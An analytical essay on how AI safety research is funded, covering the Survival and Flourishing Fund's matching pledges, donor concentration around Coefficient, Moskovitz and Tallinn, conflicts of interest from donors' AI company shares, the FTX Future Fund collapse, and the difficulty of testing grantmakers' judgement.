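A matching pledge is a promise to give if others do. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, $9.71 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or 28%, depended on outside gifts. According to the fund, Speculators had already awarded $0.88 million of this as Speculation Grants, but the groups couldn't collect it until they met the matching conditions. The other $8.83 million was pledged to 29 groups. Tallinn would pay at a rate each group had chosen, up to a limit and before a deadline. Most chose 1x, meaning $1 from Tallinn for every $1 raised. Four chose 0.25x, meaning $1 for every $4 raised.

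To claim the whole $8.83 million, the groups had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. The four groups matched at 0.25x (the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Effective Institutions Project) had to raise about $9.1 million of that.

A 1x match doubles a donor's gift only if the group would otherwise have failed to claim the full match, though fundraisers often tell donors simply that it will double their gift. Suppose a group has a $500,000 matching pledge from Tallinn and would raise $600,000 before the deadline without a new donor. If she gives $100,000, her gift brings in no extra money. If the group would have raised only $400,000 without her, her gift brings in another $100,000 from Tallinn, but he would have used that money for something else.

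If r is the matching rate and p is the chance that the group would fall short without her gift, each dollar adds v + p · r · (v − w), where w is now the value of Tallinn's next use of the money. With v at 10, w at 4 and a 30% chance of falling short, each dollar adds 11.8 at a 1x match and 10.45 at 0.25x. Both are more than the 10 an unmatched dollar adds, but well below 20.

A match can pay out in full while attracting little or no new money to the field. Suppose donors would give a group $400,000 without a match and $500,000 with one. Tallinn pays the full $500,000, but the match attracted only $100,000 in extra donations. If that $100,000 would otherwise have gone to a different alignment group, the match only moved donations within the field.

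The matching rules make this hard to measure. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* counts gifts that donors had promised before the pledge existed, as long as the money arrives afterwards. It also counts gifts from people who never heard of the match, and from foundations and companies. It excludes donations that come directly or indirectly from a funder of the round, but Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, so an ordinary grant renewal from Coefficient could qualify for his match. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* continued the programme, and Moskovitz then joined the round as a funder. If SFF applies the same rule, Good Ventures' grants shouldn't count towards the 2026 pledges, which would remove one of the easiest ways to claim a match without raising new money.

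Applicants can exclude a regular donor so that only money from new sources counts, but they have little reason to do so if they mainly want to collect the match.

### How the matching boost can distort grants

SFF also gives applicants who opt in a better chance of a grant. The algorithm first calculates the grants without matching. For each group, it then computes the ratio of the grant's value with the expected outside money to its value without that money. It multiplies every evaluator's curve for the group by this ratio, called the "leverage multiplier", and recalculates the grants.

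Suppose an evaluator thinks the next dollar does 6 units of good at a group called Gamma and 8 at a group called Delta. Gamma asks for its whole grant as a 1x match, and Delta asks for an ordinary grant. If the algorithm predicts that Gamma will claim the full match, and an outside dollar is worth as much to Gamma as one from SFF, the multiplier is 2. Gamma's value rises to 12, which puts it ahead of Delta. This ranking is right if donors give because of the match. If they would have given anyway, SFF's dollar still does only 6 units of good at Gamma, and the algorithm has taken money from the better project. For Gamma to deserve its place, at least a third of the outside money has to be given because of the match, even if that money would otherwise have done no good.

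Lower rates produce larger boosts, because each SFF dollar then appears to attract more outside money. At 0.25x, Gamma's multiplier could be as high as 5. An applicant that already expects a large grant from another funder is best placed to ask for this rate. A group waiting for a promised $4 million could request a $1 million match at 0.25x, receive the boost, and claim the full match without finding a new donor. An unknown researcher with no other supporters can't do the same, though SFF's money may matter far more to him.

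It is unclear how much this changed the 2025 grants, because SFF published only the final amounts. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, the evaluator who criticised the 2026 round called the matching system "a mess" and believed that almost everyone agreed. Evaluators heard the details only at the end, and the critic expected that several had left the settings at their defaults. SFC corrected other parts of the post in its reply but didn't dispute this one.

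A fairer version would count only gifts from donors new to the group, or only gifts above the group's total from the previous year. Either rule would add paperwork, and a group could still ask a supporter to delay a gift. Matching may be worth keeping even if it attracts little new money, because SFF also wants its grantees to depend less on Tallinn and wants other donors to have some say in how much each group receives. But those aims don't justify counting every outside dollar as though the match had caused it.

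### Why has nobody else funded it?

The formula favours projects that no one else will fund, which are also the ones other funders are most likely to have rejected for good reason. Insurers face the same problem, called adverse selection, when the people keenest to buy a policy are the ones most likely to claim. The strongest applicants have often found money already, so when a donor looks for neglected projects, one without a funder may be bad rather than neglected.

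Suppose there are 100 projects, 40 good and 60 weak. A large funder reads half of each kind and approves 80% of the good projects it reads and 10% of the weak ones, so it funds 16 good projects and 3 weak ones. That leaves 81 projects still looking for money, 24 of them good. The next donor's view of any one of these should depend on how much she knows.

| What the next donor knows about a project | Chance that it is good |
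|---|---|
| It has no funder | 30% |
| The large funder never read it | 40% |
| The large funder read it and judged it weak | 13% |
| The large funder approved of it but wasn't allowed to pay | 84% |

The last row supports taking Coefficient's advice about work that Good Ventures excludes. If Coefficient's staff investigated a conservative policy group and liked it but couldn't fund it, the donor can support a neglected project without much adverse selection. But if they passed on the group because they preferred their other options, she would be funding a project they think is worse. A refusal alone doesn't show which case applies, so she learns much more from the reason for it.

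Funders share applications more readily than their evaluations of them. In its 2026 announcement, SFF told applicants it might pass their applications to other interested funders but wouldn't otherwise share its evaluations without permission. In 2025 it agreed to share applications with the Effective Institutions Project, which expected to recommend $5 million to $15 million in grants to SFF applicants that year, according to SFF's text as reposted by Granted AI. Sharing applications gets more projects read, which helps those nobody had looked at. But a funder who receives an application without the evaluation knows only that the applicant still wants money, as in the first row of the table.

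Sharing the reasons also has a drawback. The large funder in the example rejected 27 weak projects and, by mistake, 4 good ones. If every other donor follows its notes, those 4 will never get money. A second funder with the same accuracy that assessed all 31 independently would fund about 3 of the good projects, but also about 3 weak ones. If it spent the same time on 31 projects that nobody had read, it would fund about 10 good ones and 2 weak ones. Unread applications should therefore usually come first. A second look at rejected ones makes most sense for a funder who has reason to think the first reader was biased or lacked the right expertise.

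A funder can get most of the benefit of both independent judgment and other funders' information by forming a view before reading their notes. If she likes a project and then finds that another funder rejected it because the founder had misreported earlier results, she has learned something important she might have missed. If the only reason given is that the work didn't fit the other funder's strategy, she can ignore the rejection and fund the project.

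## Dependence on a few donors, and conflicts of interest

A second funder's opinion is useful only if it is independent of the first one's, but many of the funds that support alignment are connected. Some share a donor, while others have different donors who take advice from people who think alike, so they miss the same things. Some donors also own shares in the AI companies their grantees study, which gives them a financial conflict of interest.

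Dependence on a few donors and conflicts of interest can each exist without the other, though critics often treat them as one problem. If a retired dentist with no AI shares and no views on alignment funded an entire alignment lab, the lab would depend on a single donor but her money would create no conflict of interest. If a thousand Anthropic engineers who own stock in the company each gave $1,000 to a group that evaluates Anthropic's models, the group would have a conflict of interest even though losing any one donor would barely affect it. A second donor would make the dentist's lab more secure, but a donation from another Anthropic engineer would not reduce the evaluators' conflict of interest.

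### Coefficient's share of the money

Coefficient accounts for 72% of listed giving in 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) and 54% of expected giving in 2026 ($1 billion of $1.85 billion), according to Manifund's figures. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. By this measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and will have about 3 in 2026, although Manifund lists 13.

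Double counting barely affects the result. Coefficient's share rises by only half a percentage point if we remove all of BlueDot's 2026 grants, the $2.8 million that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent through Manifund by November, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million in Lightcone Commons.

The forecasts affect Coefficient's share more. That share is about 61% if Longview only doubles its 2025 total, instead of reaching the $200 million target it has taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation pays out only the $130 million it described in June.

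A broader definition of the field would make its funding look less concentrated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reports that ten foundations have committed $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a coalition that wants to reduce AI developers' control over the technology. Counting $100 million a year from Humanity AI would lower Coefficient's 2026 share to about 51%. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, says Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors will manage a pooled fund for the coalition. These foundations bring a different outlook as well as new money, but they focus mainly on who builds AI and who benefits from it, so an interpretability researcher may get little funding from them.

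### Fewer donors than funds

Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the field's funding differs from Coefficient's, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money and the couple also give outside Coefficient. Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million of SFF's 2026 main round, or 46%, and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's AI money came from the couple, they would provide about 56% of the field's total in 2026. Across all causes, about a fifth of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors. If the same is true of its AI grants, the couple's share is about 45%. The same two assumptions give 72% and 58% for 2025, so their share has fallen under either assumption.

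Tallinn's share has fallen further. He paid for all of SFF's 2025 round, about 6% of that year's total. In 2026 he gave $34.10 million through SFF and offered up to $10 million to Lightcone Commons, together about 2.4% of the year's total. He is still much more important to groups that Coefficient won't fund than that percentage suggests.

A grantee's many funders can depend on the same few donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund, and presents this variety as protecting the group's independence. The main donors are Moskovitz and Tuna at Coefficient, Tallinn at SFF, and the Schmidts at Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient has also supported the Georgetown centre. According to the Frontier Model Forum's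 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, along with two other foundations and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FAR.AI is safer with five funders than with one, but all five have received money, directly or through Coefficient, from at least one of the same three wealthy households.

Funds that share a major donor can still evaluate applications independently. In late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time with different evaluators, though SFF says that Tallinn was the largest funder of both. An applicant whom one set of evaluators misunderstood had a second chance with the other, but if Tallinn had lost his money, the applicant's chances at both funds would have fallen.

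Suppose a group needs $2 million and raises half from each of two sources. The table shows how much it could lose.

| The two sources | If Moskovitz stops giving | If Coefficient's staff lose confidence in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz through Coefficient, and Moskovitz through SFF | $2 million | $1 million |
| Moskovitz through Coefficient, and another donor whom Coefficient advises | $1 million | Up to $2 million |
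| Moskovitz through Coefficient, and Tallinn through SFF | $1 million | $1 million |

Recruiting new donors protects Coefficient's grantees from a change in Moskovitz's fortunes or opinions, but it protects them less from Coefficient's own mistakes unless the new donors often reject its advice.

### Grantees who advise funders

Funders that don't share money may still consult the same people. According to Manifund, the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who has made grants for Open Philanthropy. Coefficient has funded work by another member, Percy Liang of Stanford, on a test of AI hacking skills. Lowe Lundin, who moved from Astralis to the Transformative AI Fund, is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, so he might assess the same applicant at more than one fund.

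Shared advisers can also have a stake in the outcome. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which itself depends on donations. People who lead research groups often know best which other groups do good work, but they also compete with those groups for staff and money. Barring evaluators from rating their own employer removes the most obvious conflict, but they can still argue against a rival in the evaluators' meetings.

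Grant evaluators who work in the field know more about the research than outsiders would. It makes more sense for a funder to keep these insiders than to pay more outsiders, and to tell the donor whom each insider works for, what funding their employer is seeking, and which applicants they compete with. The donor can then give less weight to an evaluator's opinion of a rival and still rely on their opinion of everyone else.

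### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has suddenly lost one of its largest donors before. Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 and hoped to give at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's whole team resigned, saying the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

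Groups that had counted on a promised grant had to cut their plans or find the money elsewhere. Those that had already received money risked having to repay it, because a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments made in the two years before the company failed. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its payments fell within that period. For example, a group that had been promised $900,000 and had already received and spent $300,000 would lose the remaining $600,000 and might have to repay the $300,000.

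Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return the roughly $26.8 million it had received from FTX's foundation and related companies in 2022. The Alignment Research Center chose to give up a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

Other funders replaced some of the lost money. Open Philanthropy invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees, but raised its standards for new grants because it expected the field to have much less money. SFF advertised its Speculation Grants to groups that needed money quickly, and its round for the second half of 2022 distributed more than it had estimated. This help kept some projects going, but it left the field even more dependent on Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn.

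Grantees and funders now take more precautions, such as limits on any one funder's share of a group's income and SFF's matching pledges. Transformer found that charities hoping for Anthropic money still have FTX in mind. Sam Anschell of Coefficient, for example, urged them to prepare for more media attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct". FTX isn't the only reason for these precautions. Another is to help policy groups look independent.

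Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that Anthropic employees' gifts wouldn't be subject to the same clawbacks even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. Charities would therefore keep money they had already received, but a group that had hired ten people because of a pledge might never receive the money to pay them.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

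FTX's failure removed one large donor, but a crash in AI shares could hurt several at once. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under its earlier name) also invested. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation together expect to give about $1.43 billion in 2026, or 77% of the total. That is an upper limit on how much of their giving is exposed to such a crash, because these donors have other assets, some of Coefficient's money comes from other people, and the 2021 investors may have sold or given away some of their shares.

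The only detailed figures for Good Ventures come from a hostile source, Kevin Bass (2026), who posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He writes that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into the foundation and that they now make up most of its portfolio. By his account, their value rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

Chen asked several people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One of them said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. If Bass's figure is right, such a fall would cost Good Ventures about $6.2 billion, or roughly six years of Coefficient's AI commitments at the 2026 rate. Chen suspects both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI.

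TNW argues that the budget for checking AI companies would then shrink just as the case for checking them became stronger. One of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in that world. Which view is right depends on why the shares fell. If AI progress stalled, the field would have more time and could manage with less money. If the shares fell after a serious accident, or because the government shut Anthropic down in favour of a competitor (a possibility Chen raises), the remaining companies might need more scrutiny. Good Ventures could reduce this risk by selling shares gradually and keeping the proceeds in assets that don't depend on AI.

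Company employees are a growing source of the same conflict. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review them.

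Suppose a reviewer with a $10 million budget gets $4 million of it from 80 Anthropic employees, who each give $50,000. If one of them stopped giving, the reviewer would lose 0.5% of its income. But a report that angered the company's staff, or lowered the value of their shares, could put 40% at risk. The reviewer wouldn't own any Anthropic stock, so it might technically comply with a rule about financial interests and still have a strong reason to go easy on the company.

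### Who refuses money from whom

Some organisations have rules to prevent this. The table is based mainly on what they told Transformer or had published by March 2026.

| Organisation | Policy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates AI models | No money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with on major risk decisions | Gifts from other staff |
| Astralis | No money from major AI companies or their employees | Gifts from outside investors in those companies |
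| Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer | No money from frontier AI companies, and none at present from their employees | Grants from funders with AI shares |
| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies | The whole conflict, which it has to manage in other ways |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees | Outsiders can't tell what they would accept |
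| Coefficient | Gives away its equity in AI and biosecurity companies by default | Shares that Good Ventures already holds |

METR says that in practice it has been much stricter than its written rule and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. That is reassuring about its past decisions, but donors and readers can't hold METR to a standard it hasn't written down. The unwritten rule will also be harder to keep when thousands of Anthropic employees can sell their shares. A group with no published policy may be just as careful, but it would be wise to decide on its rules before someone offers it a large donation.

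Coefficient now invests in some companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and their value could depend on laws that its other grantees are trying to influence. To avoid this conflict of interest, Coefficient has committed to immediately donating any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, although the charity won't get any cash from the shares for some time.

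The separation isn't complete, because Coefficient already gives the Against Malaria Foundation large grants. If the shares brought the charity $100 million and Coefficient responded by cutting its own grants to the charity by $60 million, Coefficient would have $60 million more for other causes, almost as if it had kept part of the shares. It could prevent this by promising not to count the proceeds when deciding how much to give the charity. The rule leaves a far larger gap because it covers only new investments by Coefficient, and the Anthropic stake that Bass describes is older.

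### The charge of capture

Bass makes the most sweeping accusation. He argues that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares fund most of the organisations that warn about AI, as well as the funders behind METR, which Dario Amodei has proposed as an outside evaluator of Anthropic's models. In his account, Anthropic's growth gives these organisations more money to warn the public, the warnings create demand for regulation, and the same network supplies the experts who would carry it out. If Anthropic failed, much of the network would fail with it. Bass concludes that METR can't give an independent assessment, and he wants Congress to investigate.

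The argument is stronger without the suggestion of a plot. If donors with Anthropic shares prefer groups that think safety and rapid AI development are compatible, those groups will hire more people and publish more research, while groups that want to stop Anthropic stay small. The field would then lean towards conclusions acceptable to Anthropic, even if every researcher were honest and nobody took orders. Researchers also know that their next job may be at Anthropic or at another of Coefficient's grantees.

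The shares give any one group only a weak reason to protect Anthropic. If a critical report lowered the share price by 5%, Good Ventures would lose about $385 million on Bass's figures. If it gives away a tenth of its assets each year, and half of that goes to AI, AI grants would fall by about $19 million a year. A group that receives 2% of Coefficient's AI money, or $20 million a year, would lose about $400,000 a year. But it would lose the whole $20 million if Coefficient disliked the report and refused to renew the grant. The funder's power to refuse a grant therefore matters far more than the share price, and it would keep that power even if Good Ventures sold every share. A foundation's assets also have to go to charity, so Moskovitz can't simply take the profits from shares he has donated.

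Coefficient's money can pay for scrutiny of a leading AI company. The chief scientist of Redwood, which Coefficient funds, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, according to TNW. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so the investigation is weak evidence of how grantees treat Anthropic.

SFF provides better evidence. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, let the leaders of MIRI direct some of his money, although MIRI wants governments to halt the race to build more capable AI. He and Moskovitz also supported PauseAI Global, which has a similar goal. A halt could make Anthropic's shares almost worthless, so a donor who wanted only to protect the shares would have refused. If Moskovitz's $480,000 grant raised the chance of that loss by even one in ten thousand, it would cost Good Ventures an expected $770,000, again using Bass's figures.

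A sceptic could reply that small grants to campaigners who are unlikely to succeed are a cheap way to look independent. Moskovitz's grant to PauseAI Global was less than 2% of what he gave through SFF in 2026, and SFF's evaluators had recommended it. It would be stronger evidence of independence if Coefficient's own staff recommended large grants to groups that openly oppose Anthropic. Coefficient's public grant lists are too incomplete to show whether they do, and PauseAI US's complaint doesn't settle it either.

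The evidence therefore suggests that at least one investor in Anthropic, Tallinn, is willing to fund its opponents. It doesn't rule out a gradual tilt towards groups that the company finds easier to work with. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the personal stakes that other players do. That may well be true of Coefficient's staff, but it doesn't address Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic. Coefficient could address them by publishing how many Good Ventures holds, when it plans to sell them, and who at the foundation can influence grants to groups that assess the company.

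### What refusing the money would cost

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the field would have very little left if it refused money from Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation. The other funders expect to give about $418 million in 2026, or 23% of the total. That is slightly more than Coefficient gave in 2025, so the field would survive, but nearly half of it is Longview's target, which is uncertain. Some of the rest also comes from Moskovitz or Tallinn, because they support Lightcone Commons directly and Coefficient supports BlueDot.

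Large organisations would find it hardest to replace lost funding. Coefficient's latest grant to Redwood is worth about $35 million a year. Jan Beckers, a German investor and one of the newer independent funders, has committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year across all his grantees. Governments could pay for more of this work, but that wouldn't necessarily remove AI companies' influence. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among its backers.

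The argument that refusing this money would starve the field is strongest for general research. An interpretability group that studies openly available models has little reason to be lenient towards Anthropic, and refusing an engineer's donation would mostly slow down its work. The argument is weakest for an organisation whose main product is a judgement about a particular company, because extra money won't make that judgement useful if people don't believe it. METR can refuse this money without asking every other group to do the same, and funders without shares in AI companies could help by giving to METR and similar groups first.

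Donors who hold Anthropic shares can also reduce the pressure on grantees to avoid criticising the company. They could commit five years of funding at the start, pay it into an account the grantee controls, and give up any right to stop it because of what the grantee publishes. The grantee could then criticise Anthropic without worrying about losing the remaining years of funding. The drawback is that the donor could no longer stop funding a group whose work turned out to be poor.

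## How well the intermediaries choose

A donor who gives up the right to stop funding a group relies heavily on whoever chose that group. Lightcone Commons, which charges for help with such choices, concedes that philanthropists have "very few reliable proxies" for telling good grants from bad ones, and even fewer that are hard to game.

### What a fair test would need

Suppose a fund backs 20 of 100 applicants, and three years later 12 of the 20 have produced useful research. If 48 of the 80 rejected applicants have too, both groups have a success rate of 60%, and the managers would have done as well choosing at random. If only 8 of the 80 have, the managers may have chosen well, or the money may have helped whoever received it. To tell which, a tester also needs to look at the projects the managers liked but couldn't afford to fund. If those did much better than the ones the managers disliked,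 the managers can recognise good projects.

A fair test would therefore follow rejected applicants as well as funded ones. The people judging the results shouldn't know who got a grant, because they may favor projects backed by a respected fund. The tester also has to estimate what would have happened without the grant, since another funder might have paid instead. The most reliable way to do this is to choose randomly among projects close to the funding cutoff, then compare those that got grants with those that didn't.

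No funder of AI safety appears to have published a test with all these features. Several have described what happened to some of their grantees, but they rarely follow the applicants they rejected. Researchers have compared judges' opinions of the same proposals, but nobody then carried out the proposals to see which judges were right. Estimates of what would have happened without the grant are mostly guesses by the funder or the grantee.

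A good test would also need a lot of grants, because these funders expect a few great successes to provide most of the value. Suppose an ordinary fund has one great success in every 50 grants and a better fund has two. After 100 grants each, the better fund would still have no more great successes than the ordinary one about a quarter of the time. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants in 2025, so its results could provide very little evidence of its managers' judgement.

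### Giving What We Can's reviews

Giving What We Can comes closest to being an independent reviewer of these intermediaries. In 2023 it reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund to decide whether to recommend them to donors. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, it acknowledges "substantial limitations" in all its reviews, but points out that nobody had independently evaluated such evaluators before.

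The reviews of these two funds had serious limitations. The reviewers had little expertise in catastrophic risks and couldn't see all the information they wanted. Giving What We Can also disclosed a conflict of interest, because it had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its grant reports. The reviewers concluded that they knew of no clearly better option for donors. That conclusion helps a donor who has already decided to give, but it doesn't show that the grants did much good.

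The reviews can also go out of date. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can lists both funds among its next priorities for a new review, because their last one was in 2023. By 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund was making far fewer grants, so donors who followed the recommendation that year were relying on an assessment of a much busier fund.

Giving What We Can is at least willing to give negative assessments. In 2024 it decided not to rely on the charity recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, which works on animal welfare. According to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Animal Charity Evaluators had changed its programme of smaller grants after a 2023 review, and the programme passed in 2024. An outside review can therefore improve a grantmaker's work even when the review can't measure results.

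However, the reviews cover only funds that are open to the public and ready to be reviewed, and these now handle very little of the money. The Transformative AI Fund, which may be reviewed next, expects to give about 0.2% of the field's total in 2026.

### Funders' own success stories

The Long-Term Future Fund once published long explanations of its grants. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the managers say they voted independently, then discussed the applications until they agreed, and they give some of their reasons. They wrote this before the projects began, so it shows their reasoning but not whether they were right. It is mainly useful because outsiders can later compare those reasons with the results.

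Some of the same managers also run the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. They say in *Our grantmaking process*, on the fund's website, that they were the first to fund Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders were sceptical. They compare their approach to that of a venture capital firm, which backs many start-ups and profits from the few that succeed, though such a firm also has to report its losses to its investors.

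Coefficient follows up with its grantees privately. One of its few public checks on its own choices in technical safety is the search for missed opportunities that Favaloro described, which found surprisingly few excellent projects. Coefficient's staff judged which projects were excellent, so the search couldn't find good projects that they misjudged.

Manifund published a more detailed account, openly a list of "top hits", in an appeal for its 2026 regranting programme. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus grew and eventually merged with Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that if its early grant had bought shares, they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million. That is more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

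This calculation has several weaknesses. Resolution's grant shows that Coefficient thinks highly of its plans, but Resolution still has to do the research. Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000, almost 11 times what Manifund's regrantors gave. And Manifund assumes that Timaeus wouldn't have started without its money. Even if the stake was worth $7.6 million, a 32% chance that someone else would have provided the first grant is enough to reduce its expected value to $5.2 million, the cost of the whole programme.

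Some of the smaller grants on the list are more convincing. One regrantor paid $7,200 for Rob Long to spend five weeks researching AI consciousness, when he would otherwise have been applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested a version of Claude for signs of welfare. Another grant, of $2,500, was the first funding for Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. Few large funders would have considered such small requests. Manifund itself is less excited about its $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

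Manifund argues that when a few grants provide most of the value, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". If one grant was worth more than the whole budget, the program was worthwhile even if every other grant failed, as long as the failures did no harm. But the argument depends on how much the success was worth and how much credit Manifund deserves for it. Its list of successes also can't show that Manifund chooses better than other funders, because any funder with a few hundred grants could write one, and Coefficient's would probably include Timaeus too.

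The successes on Manifund's list cost about $741,000, or 14% of what its regrantors had given away. Manifund picked them partly by asking Claude to rank its past grants. It publishes the full list of grants, so anyone willing to go through it could find out what happened to the other 86%.

Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, had been more critical of an earlier experiment in which investors backed small projects and judges scored the finished work. In Manifold's *Austin's Scores*, he finds that three projects accounted for almost all the value. He had liked one of them from the start, but had thought that another was too geeky to succeed and that the third looked like a scam. He suspects that the investors, including himself, weren't very good at picking winners. Chen was working from memory, and three projects is a tiny sample, but unlike a list of successes, his account compares what he expected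 with what happened.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to follow every project he funds, in AI safety and many other fields. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, he wrote to all the grantees from two rounds, but many never replied, partly because his request went to their spam folders. Missing replies can greatly distort the measured success rate. For example, if 60 of 100 grantees reply and 40 report success, the rate among those who replied is 67%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 80%. It is probably below 67%, since people with good news have more reason to write back.

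### The grantmaking.ai round

The 2026 grantmaking.ai round produced better material for testing how well reviewers choose than any of these accounts. Three named reviewers, including Ryan Kidd of MATS, considered 581 applications for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. They screened out 143, endorsed 91 and funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. The organisers promised in *We're building grantmaking.ai* to publish all the applications, reviews and decisions. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* also requires grantees to post public updates every quarter.

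If all 33 grantees came from the endorsed group, the reviewers endorsed another 58 projects that they couldn't fund. They neither screened out nor endorsed a further 347. None of these 405 projects received money from the round, so its grants can't explain any difference between the two groups' results. If the 58 do much better than the 347 over the next few years, the reviewers' judgement will have had some value.

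Comparing the 33 grantees with the 58 others would be a better way to measure what the money achieved, but the result would be less clear. If half the grantees and 30% of the others succeeded, the gap would be barely large enough to rule out chance. The reviewers also presumably funded the projects they liked best. Drawing lots among the 91 would have made the two groups alike at the start, but the reviewers would have had to pass over some of their favourites.

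Other funders make both comparisons harder. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of the 58 may since have found funding through Lightcone Commons, helped by the published endorsement. The round also has its own selection problem, because only grantees have to post updates. Somebody would have to find the rejected applicants and ask what happened to them.

That person would also need to know why each project was not funded. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander says he funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down many good ideas because he couldn't examine them closely enough, had a conflict of interest or ran out of money. Counting these as projects he thought were bad would make his judgement look worse than it was.

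A low acceptance rate doesn't show that a funder chooses well. Alexander funded 6.4% of applications and grantmaking.ai funded 5.7%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, or about 7%. Any fund that gets far more applications than it has money for will have a rate like this, even if it picks projects at random.

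### How often expert judges agree

Until someone measures results, the next best evidence is whether experts judging the same proposal agree. If they don't, some of them are wrong or they are looking for different things.

Reviewers in other fields disagree a great deal. In 2018 the education researcher Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reported an experiment in which 43 scientists reviewed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, following the agency's procedure. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. All 25 applications had won funding, some at the second attempt, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included some very weak ones.

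University funders have noticed the same problem. Stanford Impact Labs has generalist reviewers cut more than 70 letters of interest to about 15 each year. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* attributes the noise in their scores to limited time, research outside their fields and different readings of the same scoring guide.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Three graduate students compared 60 pairs of proposals, each containing one from a published paper and one written by an AI model. The students could prefer either proposal or call it a tie, and all three gave the same verdict on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed 11% of the time.

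The most relevant study for alignment is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), by researchers and a research fellow at Anthropic. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores. *TASTE* measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

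Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Overall agreement did not improve after discussion, when it was 49%. Agreement rose only where a researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%. It reached 83% if the confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, but fewer than 20 pairs met that standard.

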